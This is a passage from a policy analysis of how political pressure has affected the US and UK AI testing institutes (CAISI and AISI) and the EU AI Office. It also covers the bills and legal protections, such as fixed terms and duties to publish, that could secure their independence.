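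A month later, two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI's leaders had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Neither report shows that CAISI has legally left the Commerce Department, and by early December there was no public sign that it had.

Critics quoted by ABC News fear the White House could alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. Supporters think closeness to the president could bring CAISI more attention and perhaps more money. They have a point about attention, since CAISI had little say over Mythos while reporting through the Commerce Department. The administration had asked Congress to increase CAISI's budget before the plan became public.

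But the critics have more evidence. CAISI stopped publishing four months before the reported move, so its place in the Commerce Department had not protected it. One of its new managers reportedly helped give the order. A report that reaches the president's advisers may influence a decision, but if nobody outside government can read it, nobody can tell whether the advisers ignored it. The US Digital Service also gained influence from its place in the White House, until a new president used that place to take it over.

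CAISI also has to compete for attention with a new group above it. In October Trump created a Super Intelligence Force whose four leaders include Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and Scott Kupor, who runs the Office of Personnel Management. The force has no statutory authority (Stan 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*), but on 9 October it announced that developers must report security incidents involving their models. If companies comply, they will do so to stay on good terms with the president. A later president could disband the force as easily as Trump created it.

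### AISI's support at home

AISI has had an easier time with its own government. Rishi Sunak's Conservative government founded it in 2023, and Labour kept it after winning the 2024 election and again when Andy Burnham replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister. Its director in September 2026, Henry de Zoete, had advised Sunak on AI. Labour was evidently willing to have him run the institute, while the Trump administration reportedly rejected Burns because of a previous employer.

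The change from "safety" to "security" in AISI's name in February 2025 affected its work. Ministers said AISI would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, and set up a team with the Home Office to study criminal uses of AI. Researchers who worried about discrimination by AI systems lost a possible ally. The narrower mission probably also made AISI easier to defend, because few politicians in any party object to stopping cyberattacks or biological weapons. AISI kept its technical staff and continued to test models and publish.

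Transformer attributes AISI's greater influence partly to its links with the rest of government. AISI works with the National Cyber Security Centre, and its former chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advised the prime minister. These links depend on people and goodwill. A hostile minister could cut AISI's budget or merge AISI with another part of its department without asking Parliament to repeal a law.

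### The 17-day interruption

The most serious political threat to AISI came from another government. On 24 September 2026 Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give AISI new models until American agencies had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) says that the request came from Cairncross's office and that a British official confirmed it to Bloomberg the next day.

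Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) reported that the administration wanted time to secure American computer systems before sharing the models with partners. This is a real concern if a model can find flaws in widely used software. But a senior official told Politico that the rule applied "because they're American companies", which suggests that the administration also wanted the first look for its own sake.

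Anthropic had already withheld Mythos 5.1 from AISI, and said that only a group of American organisations could use it. The company was working with the US government to extend access to other countries. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) described this as the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model to AISI.

The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the White House had reversed its request. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) called the reversal a sign of a softer approach to international work on AI safety. The usual figure of 17 days is the time between the newspaper reports of the request and of its reversal. Anthropic had held back a model before the first of those reports, so AISI probably lost access for longer.

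Seventeen days matters a great deal when a company may release a model within weeks of finishing it. The episode also showed that AISI's agreements with developers are only as secure as the developers' relations with Washington. Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that giving AISI the power to compel access would require legislation. They suggest that AISI reduce its dependence on early access by helping British testing companies and doing more research, for example on how to verify what AI agents have done. This work would be useful, but ministers would not learn from it what an unreleased model can do.

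### The EU AI Office has a law behind it

The EU's AI Act gives the AI Office its powers over general-purpose models. The European Commission cannot revoke those powers on its own, because changing the act requires the agreement of the European Parliament and the member states' governments.

Companies and foreign governments have still pressured the EU. In July 2025 more than 40 heads of European companies asked for a two-year pause in parts of the act, and Meta refused to sign the voluntary code that helps developers comply with the act. In August President Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules he considered unfair to American companies. In November the Commission proposed delaying the rules for "high-risk" uses of AI, such as hiring and credit decisions, by up to 16 months.

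The same proposal would have given the AI Office more responsibility for systems that developers build on their own general-purpose models. The Office's enforcement powers over those models took effect on schedule on 2 August 2026. Lobbyists had to make their case in a public legislative process that took months, whereas a single instruction stopped CAISI from publishing.

Enforcement powers had taken effect by late 2026, but there was still little enforcement because the Office was short of staff and did not expect to fill its new enforcement posts until 2027. Models on the market before August 2025 also have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission must give a company a chance to respond before fining it.

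A statute doesn't make the AI Office independent of politicians either. It is part of the Commission, whose political leaders can delay a difficult case or leave posts empty. The office also can't easily demand access to a model that a company doesn't offer in Europe, because the act applies to models on the EU market. The act probably would not have covered Mythos 5.1 while only American organisations could use it.

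### What the bills in Congress would change

Members of Congress have proposed several bills that would give CAISI a firmer basis. The Senate's version is the Future of AI Innovation Act, which Republicans Todd Young and Marsha Blackburn introduced with Democrats Maria Cantwell and John Hickenlooper on 26 February 2026, according to the U.S. Senate's *S. 3952* (2026).

The bill would establish the centre at NIST by law, along with an advisory group of outside organisations and a programme of shared AI testing sites. According to congress.wiki, it would set security rules for temporary fellows from outside government and extend until 2035 NIST's special authority to hire critical technical experts. It also calls for reviews by the Government Accountability Office and inspectors general. Standards and testing would remain voluntary.

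The hiring provisions would help CAISI replace people who leave, but would not stop a White House from removing staff. The audits would protect CAISI better, because an auditor could have asked who ordered the halt to publication and published the answer. The bill was still in committee in late August, according to Modern Action, and will lapse in early January unless Congress passes it first.

In late June, the House Science Committee considered a different bill, the committee Republicans' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026). It would give the centre a fourth name, the Center for AI Security and Innovation, and authorise $20 million a year for it, though Congress would still have to provide the money each year. The centre could hire up to 15 experts outside the normal pay rules, for as much as the vice president's official salary of roughly $290,000. Fifteen people at that rate would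 cost about $4.4 million a year, more than a fifth of the authorised budget.

The table compares the bill's text with what happened to CAISI.

| Event | What the House bill would have changed | What would protect CAISI better |
|---|---|---|
| Threat to probationary staff, 2025 | Nothing | Allowing dismissal during probation only for poor work or conduct |
| Removal of Burns, April 2026 | Little; the commerce secretary appoints the director, with no fixed term | A fixed term and limits on dismissal |
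| Little say over Mythos, 2026 | The director would have a right to join White House discussions of AI policy | A duty on officials to answer CAISI's findings in writing |
| Halt to publication, June 2026 | Nothing; publication is optional | A duty to publish, with a deadline |
| Change of name, autumn 2026 | Congress would have to approve a permanent change | No further protection needed |
| Officials reporting to the White House, autumn 2026 | Little; the centre would belong to NIST by law, but informal instructions could continue | A ban on changing technical findings for political reasons |

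The House bill would help protect CAISI from abolition, the danger that 18F faced. But nobody has tried to abolish CAISI, and its troubles have come from officials controlling its work. The bill would also expire after five years, so CAISI's supporters would then have to persuade Congress again.

In July, Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced a more ambitious House bill, the FRONTIER Act, which would create an under secretary for AI security in the Commerce Department. This official could write binding rules, receive incident reports and license the private organisations that audit developers, according to Trahan's office (2026). These powers would make companies take the new office more seriously, but would also make control of it more valuable, and the commerce secretary would choose the person in charge. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists the bill as pending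 in committee.

### Would a fixed term have saved Burns?

A fixed term helps only if the law also limits the reasons for dismissal. The director of the FBI has a ten-year term, but President Trump dismissed James Comey in 2017 after less than four years. The head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics has a four-year term, but Trump dismissed Erika McEntarfer in August 2025, hours after the bureau published weak employment figures.

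Congress could let CAISI's director be dismissed only for misconduct or neglect of duty. An administration might ignore the limit or challenge it in court, where judges have recently been sympathetic to presidents who want to remove officials. Even if a dismissed director sued and won, the case could last beyond the end of the director's term. Still, the limit would have made the White House give a reason for removing Burns, and having worked for Anthropic is neither misconduct nor neglect.

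A fixed term would not have kept Fall, who resigned, or filled the vacancy he left. Congress could address such vacancies by limiting how long an acting director may serve, or by naming a career deputy who takes over automatically.

Ordinary staff, by contrast, are losing protection. In early June 2026 Trump moved about 8,000 federal employees into Schedule Policy/Career, which makes them easier to dismiss, according to AIP's *The Week of June 8, 2026* (2026). The administration had expected to cover far more, 50,000, but evaluators who draft standards or advise on policy could still be moved later.

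### A duty to publish

A duty to publish would have most directly addressed what happened to CAISI in June. The labour statistics bureau, for comparison, announces the dates of its reports in advance, so people notice if one is missing. It kept publishing employment figures after McEntarfer's dismissal, although a government shutdown disrupted them that autumn.

A workable law might give CAISI 60 days after a model's release to publish a summary that names the model, lists the kinds of danger CAISI tested for and states whether it found a serious one. Technical details that would help an attacker could go into a classified annex for the relevant committees of Congress. If officials withheld the public summary, they would have to tell those committees why.

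The House bill also forbids CAISI from making public any information from a developer without the developer's consent. Companies need a promise like this before they hand over trade secrets, but a company could use it to block an embarrassing report. The law could protect the design of a model while allowing CAISI to publish its own conclusions.

Reporting duties also need someone to enforce them. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, complained in October that the Commerce Department had not formally answered any of her oversight requests in nearly two years, according to House Science Committee Democrats' *Lofgren Requests Answers to Outstanding Oversight Requests* (2026). She gave it until 6 November to reply. As a member of the minority, she could not issue a subpoena on her own.

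Outside groups have met similar resistance. The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued for documents about the administration's voluntary testing scheme and reached an agreement with the government in September. Cairncross's office then declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. A requirement to publish by a fixed date is harder to evade than a request for documents, because outsiders don't have to know what to ask for.

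### A legal basis for AISI

Labour promised in its 2024 manifesto binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful AI models, but in November 2026 AISI still had no power to demand a model. A law could give it that power and protect its management.

Britain already has a model in the Office for Budget Responsibility, which publishes the official economic and public finance forecasts. Parliament established it by statute in 2011 and required it to publish forecasts at least twice a year. The chancellor can appoint or dismiss the office's chair only with the consent of a House of Commons committee. Similar rules would make it harder for a minister to replace AISI's director after an unwelcome report or to keep the report secret.

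They would have helped much less in September 2026, when the pressure came from Washington. A British law could require developers to let AISI test any model before they sell it in the United Kingdom. If the White House then told a company to wait, the company could obey both governments by delaying its British release, leaving both AISI and British customers without the model. The law might not apply to a model as restricted as Mythos 5.1.

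Legal power would still strengthen Britain's position, because a company that wanted British customers would have its own reason to ask the White House for permission. An agreement between the two governments would address the problem more directly. It could limit how long American agencies may examine a model before AISI receives it, and let AISI staff with security clearance see the most dangerous results sooner. Either government could break it, but AISI would at least know when a delay had exceeded the agreed limit.
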